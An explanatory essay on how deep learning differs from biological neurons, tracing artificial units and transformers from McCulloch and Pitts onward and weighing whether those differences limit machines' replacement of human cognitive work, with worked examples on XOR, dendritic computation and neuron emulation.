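# How deep learning differs from biological neural computation, and whether the differences limit the replacement of human cognitive work

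## Artificial and biological neural networks: the basics

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding systems. Its programs, called artificial neural networks, consist of simple computing elements with adjustable connections between them. The earliest design for such an element, published in 1943, was a simplified description of a nerve cell. After eighty years of engineering, the networks learn by a procedure that no one has found in a brain, typically need far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and run on hardware that has little in common with living tissue.

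Researchers disagree about whether these differences limit which human work the networks can take over. Some think a machine that lacks the brain's mechanisms will fall short at some kinds of mental work. Others think the mechanism doesn't matter if the results are good enough. Some of the differences may even favour the machine. Judging between these positions requires some knowledge of how both kinds of network operate.

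### Artificial units and networks

An artificial unit takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each input by a weight, which is an adjustable number belonging to the connection on which that input arrives. It adds up the products, adds one more adjustable number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In symbols:

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, w·x the sum of the products, b the bias and f the function. A common choice for f is max(0, z), which leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero.

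A unit with inputs 1, 0.5 and 2 and weights 0.8, −1 and 0.3 multiplies each input by its weight to get 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9. A bias of −0.2 brings the total to 0.7, and since that is positive, the output is 0.7. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 2, its product becomes −2, the total falls to −0.8 and the output is 0. Because its weight is negative, the second input lowers the total, acting much like an inhibitory connection in the brain.

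One unit can compute very little. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of such units cannot compute "one or the other but not both". Networks can compute much more when they have several layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. A "deep" network has many such layers. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

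*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. One block of the transformer's standard version feeds 512 numbers into 2,048 units and then combines their outputs into 512 numbers again. That takes about 2.1 million weights, and the network has twelve such blocks.

Training sets these weights automatically. It starts from more or less random values, runs examples through the network, measures the error of the output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error. To train their standard model, Vaswani and colleagues used about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and made 100,000 of these adjustments, which took twelve hours on one machine with eight processors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people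 use the model.

Large language models go through at least two kinds of training. In pretraining, the network predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The text supplies the right answer, so no one has to label anything. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an answer or a series of actions and receives a score. Training then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

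The transformer is the architecture of most of these models. Its distinctive operation is attention, through which each position in a text draws on other positions. For every position the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of the others by multiplying them number by number and summing, and converts the results into proportions that add up to one. The output for that position is the average of all the values, weighted by those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

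Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax is the conversion into proportions and d is the length of each key. At the word "it", for example, the average may draw mostly on the noun to which "it" refers. The result then passes through a block of ordinary artificial units, and the next layer repeats the process. The proportions change with every new text, whereas the weights that produce the queries, keys and values do not.

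### Biological neurons

A neuron also has many inputs and one output. It receives signals mostly on its dendrites, branches that spread from the cell body, and sends signals along a single fibre, the axon, which may divide to reach many other cells. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and occurs either in full or not at all. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A typical neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses.

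The strength of a synapse is the nearest biological counterpart of a weight. Synaptic plasticity, which is lasting change in that strength, is the leading account of how brains store what they learn. Plasticity continues while the animal acts, so a brain has no separate training phase after which its connections freeze. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can act on large populations of neurons at once, changing how readily the cells fire and how readily their synapses change. The formula y = f(w·x + b) has no term for neuromodulators and leaves out most of what happens inside a dendrite.

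Much of the processing behind perception, language and planning happens in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, where neurons lie in layers and connect densely within and between regions. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual counts: the whole brain has 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells, and the cortex has 16 billion, or 19%, of the neurons.

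The estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons is less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains. That study's mean was 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73 to 99 billion for the average. A second study, which used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, found an average of 67.3 billion, with a confidence interval that barely overlaps the first. Roberto Lent, whose group carried out the second study, nonetheless defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), citing the difficulty of working with post-mortem human brains.

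Data from nine brains are not enough to establish the second digit of the human neuron count, but "tens of billions" is safe and precise enough for a comparison with machines. A more common mistake is to compare the number of neurons with the number of weights in a language model. Weights correspond to synapses, and the brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons.

### From the nerve cell to the transformer

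In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943), a neuroscientist and a logician, worked out what a network of neurons could compute, using only a few facts about them. Their model neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when enough excitatory synapses are active at once, unless any inhibitory synapse is active. The wiring never changes. Every synapse connects an axon directly to a cell body, so the model has no dendrites.

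The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on that year's physics prize, describes the McCulloch-Pitts neuron as forming a weighted sum of binary signals. That is a fair summary, though in the 1943 model an input's "weight" was just the number of synapses it had on the receiving cell, and no learning rule adjusted it.

McCulloch and Pitts proved that any net of this kind without loops corresponds to an expression in propositional logic extended with time, and they showed how to build a net from such an expression. One of their example nets reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if it touches the skin for longer. The net has a "heat" neuron that fires if the cold receptor was active and then stopped firing, and a "cold" neuron that fires if the receptor was active for two time steps in a row.

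They also knew that real nets learn. They argued that a net whose connections change can be replaced by a fictitious net with fixed connections that behaves in the same way. But neither of them considered this equivalence "a factual explanation" of learning, which they described as an enduring change that survives sleep, anaesthesia and coma. They therefore already distinguished what a network does from how it does it.

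Over the next fifteen years, researchers added learning to the models. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" that learned to sort patterns. It had a retina of on-off points with random connections to a set of association units, each of which fired when the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs reached a threshold. Experience changed a "value" attached to each association unit, and this value set the strength of the unit's output. A modern network instead has a separate adjustable number for each connection.

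Rosenblatt deliberately left out much biological detail, because a good deal of it was unknown and he wanted to study properties common to intelligent systems in general. But he thought some details mattered a great deal. Earlier models in the style of McCulloch and Pitts relied on exact wiring, which he considered unrealistic, and he held that no refinement of their principles could account for biological intelligence. He was inferring a limit from a missing feature, but it was a limit on explaining the brain, not on how well a machine could perform.

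The next idea borrowed from biology came from research on vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two types of cell in the visual cortex: simple cells, which respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle, and complex cells, which respond to the same feature across a wider area. They proposed that these cells form a hierarchy, with later stages responding to more complicated features and depending less on their position. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a working network based on this proposal. One layer of cells detects a feature, and the next responds if any of several neighbouring detectors is active, so a small shift of the image makes little difference. After several such stages, the network recognises a pattern wherever it appears.

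Fukushima's cells put out graded numbers, which he interpreted as the firing rates of real neurons. The outputs of artificial units can still be read this way. He acknowledged where his network departed from biology or went beyond what was known about it. He noted that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form. His network also required every cell in a group to have the same input weights at shifted positions, and he wrote that no one knew whether real synapses develop under such a constraint. The constraint is very useful for engineering because whatever the network learns about a shape at one position applies at all the others.

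Convolutional networks kept this sharing of weights and added backpropagation. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten postal codes in 1989. In 2012 a much larger one, AlexNet, beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising objects in photographs, which set off the present wave of investment. Both neuroscience and physics supplied ideas in these decades. In *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton with using tools from physics to develop methods that underlie today's machine learning.

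The transformer came from machine translation. The leading systems before it processed a sentence one word at a time, so engineers could not split the work on a single sentence across many processors. Vaswani and colleagues justified their design by three measures, none of them biological: the amount of computation per layer, the share of it that can run in parallel, and the number of steps a signal must take between distant words. Their larger model scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, over two points better than any earlier system. The word "attention" comes from psychology, but in the transformer it refers to the weighted average described above. Between its attention steps, a transformer still uses units that sum their inputs and apply a cut-off, as the 1943 units did.

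### Cognitive labour and substitution

Cognitive labour is work that produces information, a judgement or a decision, such as drafting a contract, reading an X-ray, writing software or planning an experiment. A task is a piece of work whose result someone can assess. A job is the set of tasks that one person does and is responsible for.

Substitution means that a machine does a task in place of a person rather than helping the person do it. A machine can substitute for a person at one task without replacing the person's whole job. If a program drafts a translation and a translator corrects it, the machine has taken over the drafting, but the translator still has a job. However, if correcting takes less time than drafting did and demand does not grow, four translators may be enough where ten were needed before. Evidence that a model performs one task well is therefore not enough to support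 a claim about jobs, which also requires evidence about the other tasks those jobs involve.

Physical work, such as bricklaying or nursing care, is relevant here only where a cognitive job depends on it. For example, a chemist may need to synthesize a compound to test a hypothesis. A machine that can propose the hypothesis but cannot get the synthesis done has taken over only part of the chemist's work.

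## In what sense deep learning is related to the brain

People who call deep learning "brain-like" may be making any of four claims:

- Engineers borrowed ideas for it from research on brains (the inspiration claim).
- A deep network is a simplified model of a brain, or part of one, and scientists can study it to learn how the original works (the model claim).
- A deep network computes the same function as some part of a brain, meaning that it gives the same outputs for the same inputs (the function claim).
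- It computes that function by the same mechanism, going through the same steps (the mechanism claim).

The history of the artificial unit and the convolutional network confirms the inspiration claim, but the other three claims need separate evidence. Cronin (2014), in *It works like the brain. So?*, compared three projects of the time. Blue Brain, a neuroscience simulation, modelled many types of neuron in detail, including their spikes. Google's deep learning group used units that were nearly all alike and did not spike. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had no neurons at all, but its possible answers competed until one won, and similar competitions go on throughout the brain. Cronin complained that "like the brain" was true of all three but not very informative, because neuroscientists did not know which features of the brain matter to its computation. They still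 don't know, and Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, describes the mechanisms behind human learning as a largely open question.

Face recognition shows that some of these claims can hold while others fail. The inspiration claim holds because the convolutional networks that recognize faces draw on Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. The function claim also holds for ordinary photographs. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that deep networks are the only models of vision that identify faces about as well as people do.

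The claim that networks and brains share a mechanism has less support. Turning a picture upside down impairs people's recognition of faces more than of other objects, and many psychologists think this is because the brain handles faces in a special way. Some networks show the same pattern. But Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, reply that the special effect for faces disappears when a network trains on equally many images per category. If a network has learned to tell apart birds of one species, turning the picture upside down impairs its recognition of birds about as much as of faces. In most experiments on people, the effect remains larger for faces even among experts in another category. This may be because birdwatchers have had much more practice with faces than with birds, in which case the same explanation could apply to networks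 and people. Still, most of the evidence so far points to a different mechanism.

A network and a person may agree on every upright photograph but disagree on upside-down ones, so saying that they compute "the same function" has a definite meaning only for a stated range of inputs. For an employer, the relevant range is the inputs that occur in the job.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, by what steps, and in what physical medium. For face recognition the answers look roughly like this:

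| Level | Question | In a person | In a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | Who this is, whatever the light and angle, but also their mood and where they are looking | Which of the known identities best fits the photograph |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Largely unknown | Layers of weighted sums, with weights set by backpropagation |
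| Physical | What carries out the steps? | Neurons, synapses, spikes, neuromodulators | Transistors on a chip |

Goals belong to the computational level. Engineers write down a network's goal as a formula for its error, but researchers have to infer the brain's goal, and they disagree about what it is. Much of the work comparing networks with human vision assumes that the visual system evolved to classify objects. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) questions that assumption. Their later reply describes a rival view, in which the visual system builds a representation of the objects around us and how their parts fit together, and classification is one of several uses for it.

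Learning rules belong to the algorithmic level. Two systems can have the same goal, such as reducing errors, but use different procedures for determining which connections to change.

It is harder to tell whether spikes are part of the brain's algorithm or only the medium that implements it. If a neuron conveys information only through its firing rate, as in Fukushima's reading, spikes are just the medium, and a network can replace each rate with a number. If the exact timing of spikes carries information, timing is part of the algorithm, and a network that uses only rates omits it.

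Rothschild makes his case for learning from AI at the computational level. He concedes that current systems train on far more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological implementation and fail in ways that people do not. But psychologists lack a developed theory of how people learn, and machines now learn several of the same things, including language, chess and how to recognize new objects. He therefore treats the machines as a provisional model of human learning and asks what would follow if the model were a good one. This modest use of the comparison is reasonable, but a similarity at the computational level leaves out the resources each learner needs. Two learners may solve the same problem by correcting their errors, yet one may need a thousand times as many examples as the other.

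### What follows from multiple realizability

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the physical medium mattered very little. He pointed out that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century Analytical Engine was purely mechanical in design yet equivalent in principle to an electronic computer. He advised looking for similarities of function between computers and nervous systems, rather than emphasizing, as people often did, that both run on electricity.

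Turing also considered the objection that a digital computer might be unable to imitate the nervous system because the nervous system is continuous. A digital computer is a discrete-state machine, which jumps from one definite state to another. Turing agreed that the nervous system is certainly not such a machine, since a small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

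Turing answered using his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His example was a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which calculated with rotating shafts. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would type when asked for the value of π. But it could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and the interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two machines apart. Turing thus gave up on exact prediction and kept a looser version of the function claim, that the machine gives the right sort of answer. The reply works if the computer can find the right probabilities, which is easy for π but is most of the problem in imitating a person's conversation.

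Philosophers now use the term multiple realizability for the general idea that different physical systems can have the same function or the same mental state. Hilary Putnam defended it in the 1960s by arguing that pain cannot be identical to one particular state of the human brain, since an octopus, with a very different nervous system, can presumably be in pain too.

If Putnam is right, a system's lack of neurons does not prove that it lacks any particular ability that neurons provide. But it doesn't follow that every other mechanism can provide the same abilities, or do so with a practical amount of time and memory. Suppose a system receives 100 on-off signals and has to report whether the number of "on" signals is odd. It could store every pattern with an odd number of "on" signals and check each input against the list, but the list would have 2⁹⁹ entries, or about 6 × 10²⁹, which is too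 many to ever store. It could also compute exactly the same function in 100 steps by going through the signals in order and flipping a single switch at every "on".

The same caution applies to a mathematical result that defenders of neural networks often cite. Golan and colleagues note that networks are "universal approximators", which can approximate any function or process in a very broad class as closely as one likes. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) use this result in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* to answer critics who say that networks cannot manipulate symbols as people do. The theorems establish that a suitable network exists, but not that its size would be practical or that training would find it from the available data. Whether a brain function would take too many resources to reproduce depends on that function and the particular machines used, not on multiple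 realizability.

If many mechanisms can produce the same function, then matching outputs are poor evidence that a network works like the brain. Doerig and colleagues accept this, and say a network should match people in both behaviour and internal activity before anyone calls it human-like.

### The dispute over networks as models of the brain

Neuroscientists and psychologists have disagreed about the model claim for a decade. Its supporters treat deep networks as models of the brain, not as small brains. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Blake Richards and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists describe brain circuits in the terms engineers use for networks: an objective, a learning rule and an architecture. Doerig and colleagues developed this into a research programme. They argue that a network connects levels that other theories treat separately, because it consists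 of simple units, takes in raw images or sounds, learns, and produces behaviour that experimenters can compare with a person's. Researchers can then add biological details one at a time and see which matter.

Current networks differ from brains in many known ways, so supporters of this programme need to explain why the differences do not refute it. Doerig and colleagues draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described a research programme as a core of assumptions that researchers hold fixed while they test and replace more specific hypotheses. For example, when planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. In the neural network programme, the core assumption is that networks are the right language for theories of the brain, and any particular network is a hypothesis that can be replaced.

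Doerig and colleagues take their main example of progress from vision research. In the early 2010s, the leading networks passed signals in only one direction and learned from huge sets of labelled photographs. Critics objected that the visual cortex is full of feedback connections and that children don't learn from millions of labelled pictures. Researchers then built networks with feedback, which modelled the later part of the brain's response to an image better, and networks that learned without labels, which matched the brain about as well as the earlier ones had. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the shortcomings of networks show researchers where to go next rather than prevent progress.

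Researchers could continue a programme indefinitely if they treated every failure as a guide to what to try next. Lakatos judged a programme by whether it kept producing new predictions that turned out to be right, and this one has produced some. For instance, researchers have used networks to design images that make chosen neurons fire more strongly than any natural picture does.

Bowers and colleagues dispute the belief that deep networks are the best available models of human vision. That belief rests largely on how well networks predict people's errors and recordings of brain activity. They borrow a comparison from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two have nothing in common inside. They argue that finding out whether two systems work alike requires controlled experiments that change one feature of the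 image at a time.

When researchers alter images to test what networks rely on, they often find something no person would use. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues added a single pixel to photographs, at a position that depended on the category of the object shown. The networks learned to sort the photographs by the pixel and ignored the objects, even when the pixel was barely visible to people. Robert Geirhos and colleagues filled the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw a cat, but standard networks of the time tended to classify the image by the skin.

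*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the critique together with replies from other researchers. Golan and colleagues granted that existing networks fail to explain many findings from psychology, but noted that no other model explains them all either. They argued that a list of failed networks cannot refute networks in general, just as a list of false sentences cannot refute a language. Wichmann (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, acknowledged a series of failures but observed that such failures tend not to last. Some newer networks, including a very large vision transformer, rely on shape much as people do. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, were less optimistic. They found that as networks became more accurate, their strategies moved further from human ones, and they called for different training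 data and learning algorithms.

Bowers and colleagues replied that they had never proposed abandoning deep networks, and that improving them was one of the four approaches they recommended. They also listed cases in which networks behave like people, such as networks that learn without labels and are subject to some of the same illusions about how glossy a surface is. They disputed the claim that deep networks are the "best" models of vision. They saw no reason to require a model of vision to handle photographs, since some older models that accept only line drawings explain more about how people perceive an object's parts. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, traces much of this controversy to different ideas of what counts as progress in neuroscience. The exchange supports that view, since one side wants a model that does the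 whole task and the other wants a model that explains particular experiments.

Bowers and colleagues are right that good predictions alone do not show that a network shares a mechanism with the brain, and the replies mostly don't claim that they do. The critique also does not rule out a better network, as their critics point out.

Both camps report the finding that matters most for the replacement of human work. Doerig and colleagues, who defend the model claim, write that better performance on engineering tasks has stopped bringing networks closer to the brain. Accuracy rose while likeness stalled or fell, so a network evidently does not have to become more brain-like to get better at a task. But the pixel experiment shows how a different mechanism can still matter to an employer. A network that sorts pictures by a stray pixel will score very well only as long as the pictures contain that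 pixel.

### The argument from difference

Many arguments that deep learning cannot replace some kind of human work start from a feature of the brain that networks lack. With the missing steps filled in, such an argument has three premises:

1. Deep learning lacks mechanism M (the absence premise).
2. Nothing without M can have capability C at a usable cost (the necessity premise).
3. Work W requires C (the work premise).

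If all three premises are true, deep learning cannot do W at a usable cost. If one is false, the argument fails, though its conclusion might still be true for another reason. For example, W might be checking passports, C the ability to match a face to a photograph, and M the brain's special way of handling faces. The premise that C requires M then fails, because networks match faces well and, as far as anyone can tell, do not handle them the way humans do.

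The absence premise is about particular systems at a particular date. An engineer can refute it by building M in, as happened with feedback connections, and a researcher can refute it by finding that a network has acquired M, or something that serves the same function, through training, even if M was not part of its design. Detecting the relevant information inside the network is not enough, because the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. To test whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as expected. The premise should also specify whether it covers the network alone or the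 whole product, because a network without lasting memory may come with a database that has it.

The necessity premise is the strongest claim of the three because it rules out every alternative to M. A single affordable system that has C but lacks M would refute it. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why networks of this type could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild thinks this view is no longer tenable, now that such networks beat people at chess and Go and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems. Carruthers was writing about how people and animals think, which a machine's success cannot show. But it does show that a mechanism he thought too weak for structured thinking can do tasks that seemed to require it.

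A convincing counterexample has to demonstrate the capability itself, which a high test score may not do. Millière and Buckner discuss a 2023 study in which the language model GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether a reader can follow another person's false belief. In a second study, small changes to the stories made its performance much worse. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the difficulty remains because tests designed for people rely on assumptions about how people reach their answers. Evidence for the necessity premise is harder to find. A proof that every method without M comes to require impractical amounts of resources would establish the premise. Repeated failures by existing systems support it only weakly, for the reason Wichmann gave.

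Observing the work can refute the work premise by revealing cases where someone or something does W to the required standard without C. People tend to describe a job by the abilities they use to do it, which may be more than the result requires. For example, a clerk who handles claims by letter has to understand the letters, but if claimants fill in a form with fixed boxes instead, a simple program can process most of the claims without that understanding. Job descriptions can also leave out a required ability that everyone who does the job happens to have.

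Arguments of this type often go wrong because the meaning of M changes partway through. "Networks have no spikes" is a statement about the physical level, and it is true of the networks in commercial use. "Nothing without precise timing can follow speech" is a statement about the algorithmic level. To conclude from these that networks cannot follow speech, one must also assume that only spikes can provide precise timing. That assumption is false, because computers can get precise timing from their clocks.

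### Birds and aeroplanes

The usual reply to the argument from difference is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. This is a sound reply to the necessity premise, because it shows that powered flight doesn't require flapping. Someone before 1903 might have concluded that it did, since every animal that could take off and stay up under its own power flapped.

Aeroplanes and birds both stay up because air moving past a shaped wing produces lift, so the aeroplane is less of a departure from the bird than the slogan suggests. The Wright brothers steered by twisting their machine's wings, an idea Wilbur took from watching birds. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. The early designers succeeded by keeping the wing for lift, but fixing it in place and using a propeller for thrust.

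The Wrights could choose which features of bird flight to copy because lift and drag can be measured, and they measured both on small model wings in a wind tunnel. Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because the shape of a feather makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics. There is not yet a comparable theory of thought, so nobody can say with confidence which features of the brain are essential, like the curve of the wing, and which can be dropped, like flapping. The analogy therefore gives no grounds for expecting any particular ability to survive the loss of any particular mechanism.

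Aeroplanes have not taken over everything that birds do. An airliner carries hundreds of people across an ocean at ten times the speed of a goose. A bar-tailed godwit can fly from Alaska to Tasmania without landing, using fat it gained by eating worms and clams. No aircraft finds its own fuel, heals its wings or raises young. Flight involves many abilities. Machines have surpassed birds at some of them and never attempted others, and the same may well be true of machines and human intelligence.

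Which of these abilities matter depends on the work. In 1850 Paul Julius Reuter used pigeons to carry stock prices between Brussels and Aachen, because the telegraph line had a gap there. The following year the telegraph companies closed the gap and the telegraph replaced the pigeons, although no machine of the time could fly that route.

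## Single neurons and artificial units

The neuron is an obvious place to look for any mechanism that the brain has and deep learning lacks. The standard artificial unit, y = f(w·x + b), leaves out at least four properties of a typical cortical neuron. The neuron signals in brief spikes whose timing can matter, keeps a trace of earlier inputs, processes signals in its dendrites before they reach the cell body, and generally either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Networks of ordinary units can reproduce all four properties, but some require far more resources than others.

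### Spikes, state and sign

The output of a standard unit depends only on the inputs of the moment, whereas a neuron's decision to fire depends on what arrived over the preceding tens of milliseconds. The simplest model with both spikes and a memory of this kind is the integrate-and-fire neuron, which goes back to 1907. Its voltage V rises with each excitatory input, falls with each inhibitory one and otherwise leaks away:

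V(t) = λV(t − 1) + w·x(t)

Here x(t) lists the spikes that arrive in millisecond t, and λ is a number slightly below 1 that sets the speed of the leak. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to its resting level.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives V(t) = w·x(t) + λw·x(t − 1) + λ²w·x(t − 2) and so on, which is a weighted sum of current and past inputs. If λ is 0.95, a spike that arrived 20 milliseconds ago counts about 36% as much as one arriving now. An artificial unit can compute the same sum if it also receives the recent past inputs, so the two differ only in the neuron's reset after each spike.

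In a preprint of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) simulated an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. They trained a network with a single hidden unit to predict, from the last 80 milliseconds of input, whether the neuron would fire in the current millisecond. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, the network gave the higher score to the one with the spike 99.7% of the time. It learned positive weights for excitatory synapses and negative weights for inhibitory ones, although the synapses were not labeled by type.

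A single artificial unit can model a neuron with spikes and a leaky voltage, but it needs 8,000 inputs (one for each of 100 synapses at each of 80 milliseconds) instead of 100. Recurrent networks avoid most of these extra inputs by feeding their own outputs back in at the next step. A transformer keeps no running voltage, but it can use information from earlier positions through attention.

Sending numbers instead of spikes also has the advantage that an artificial unit can pass on an exact value in one step. A neuron that signals by its firing rate needs about a tenth of a second before a rate of 60 spikes per second produces even one more spike than a rate of 50. If the timing of spikes also carries information, a network can receive the times as numbers, or divide time into short bins as Beniaguev and colleagues did.

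Dale's principle, named after the physiologist Henry Dale, is the rule that a neuron has the same kind of effect on all its targets. It holds because a neuron generally releases the same transmitter at all its synapses. It has exceptions because some neurons release more than one transmitter and the effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors. An artificial unit, by contrast, can have a positive weight to one unit and a negative weight to another.

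Allowing a unit to have both positive and negative outgoing weights saves units but doesn't let a network compute anything new. Any network whose units have outputs of zero or more can be made to obey Dale's principle by replacing each unit with two copies that receive the same inputs. One copy gets all the positive outgoing weights and the other gets all the negative ones. The new network computes the same function with at most twice as many units.

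### Exclusive-or

Minsky and Papert's "one or the other but not both" is called exclusive-or (XOR), and a little algebra shows why one standard unit cannot compute it. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂, bias b and the function max(0, z) had to give a positive output when exactly one input is on and zero otherwise. It would have to meet four conditions:

- b ≤ 0 (both inputs off)
- w₁ + b > 0 (only the first on)
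- w₂ + b > 0 (only the second on)
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (both on)

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works.

Two layers are enough. Let one hidden unit compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and another h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the output unit compute y = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂):

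| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A single human dendrite may be able to compute exclusive-or (XOR). Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They found calcium-based spikes in the dendrites that were largest when the input just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew. One active pathway therefore produces a large response and two together produce a small one, as in XOR. The recordings showed how spike size changes with input, and a computer model built on them performed the XOR.

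A single artificial unit can also do this if its activation function rises and then falls. With f(z) = max(0, 1 − |z − 1|), both weights equal to 1 and no bias, the unit outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows of the table. The impossibility proof therefore depends on the function never falling as its input grows. Even a standard network needs only two extra units to compute XOR.

### Computation in dendrites

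Dendrites can do more than XOR, largely because of the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many excitatory synapses. At rest, a magnesium ion blocks the channel. Transmitter alone opens it very little, but if the membrane voltage is already raised, the ion leaves and current flows in. That current raises the voltage further and unblocks neighbouring channels. Several synapses close together that are active within tens of milliseconds of each other can therefore set off a local NMDA spike, while the same number scattered over the cell might have little effect.

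The large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex also produce calcium spikes. These are larger, last longer, and start near the top of the apical dendrite, a long branch that reaches towards the surface of the brain. *Context association in pyramidal neurons through local synaptic plasticity in apical dendrites* describes the usual view that this layout lets the cell process two streams of input separately before combining them. Signals from the senses arrive mainly at the basal dendrites, near the cell body, while signals from higher brain areas, carrying expectations or information about the task, arrive mainly at the top of the apical dendrite.

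A cell with separate, active dendritic branches can compute some functions that a single standard unit cannot. Suppose a cell has one input each for red, green, square and circle, and should fire for a red square or a green circle, but not for a red circle or a green square. To fire for both correct pairs, a standard unit would need its four weights to total more than twice its threshold, but to stay silent for the other two pairs, it would need the same total to be at most twice the threshold. A cell with active dendrites can put the synapses for red and square on one branch and those for green and circle on another. If each branch produces a spike only when both its inputs are active, and one such spike makes the cell fire, the branches act as a hidden layer and the cell responds correctly to all four pairs.

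The synapses still have to end up in useful places with useful strengths. Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, showed in detailed simulations that adjusting its synapses is enough for a single neuron to learn computations usually attributed to networks. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* describes a simulated neuron that learns to distinguish combinations of features, such as colours and shapes. Dendrites may also carry signals that guide learning, which relates to the problem of credit assignment.

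Evidence from living animals is harder to get, because spikes from the cell body travel back into the dendrites and are difficult to distinguish from the dendrites' own activity. Attila Losonczy and colleagues used very fast voltage imaging to record from dendrites in the hippocampus of mice exploring a virtual environment, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. In July 2026, Losonczy's university, UT Southwestern (2026), announced the conclusion that dendrites appear to compute independently of the cell body.

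### Emulating one cortical neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. The neuron was a simulated layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat, with dendrites reconstructed in three dimensions and both NMDA and calcium spikes. They sent it random input patterns and trained networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond.

A single hidden unit had been enough to model the integrate-and-fire neuron. None of the many fully connected networks tested, in which every unit receives all the previous layer's outputs, fitted the pyramidal cell well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at successive moments, fitted well with seven layers of 128 channels each. It could tell a millisecond with a spike from one without a spike 99.1% of the time and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

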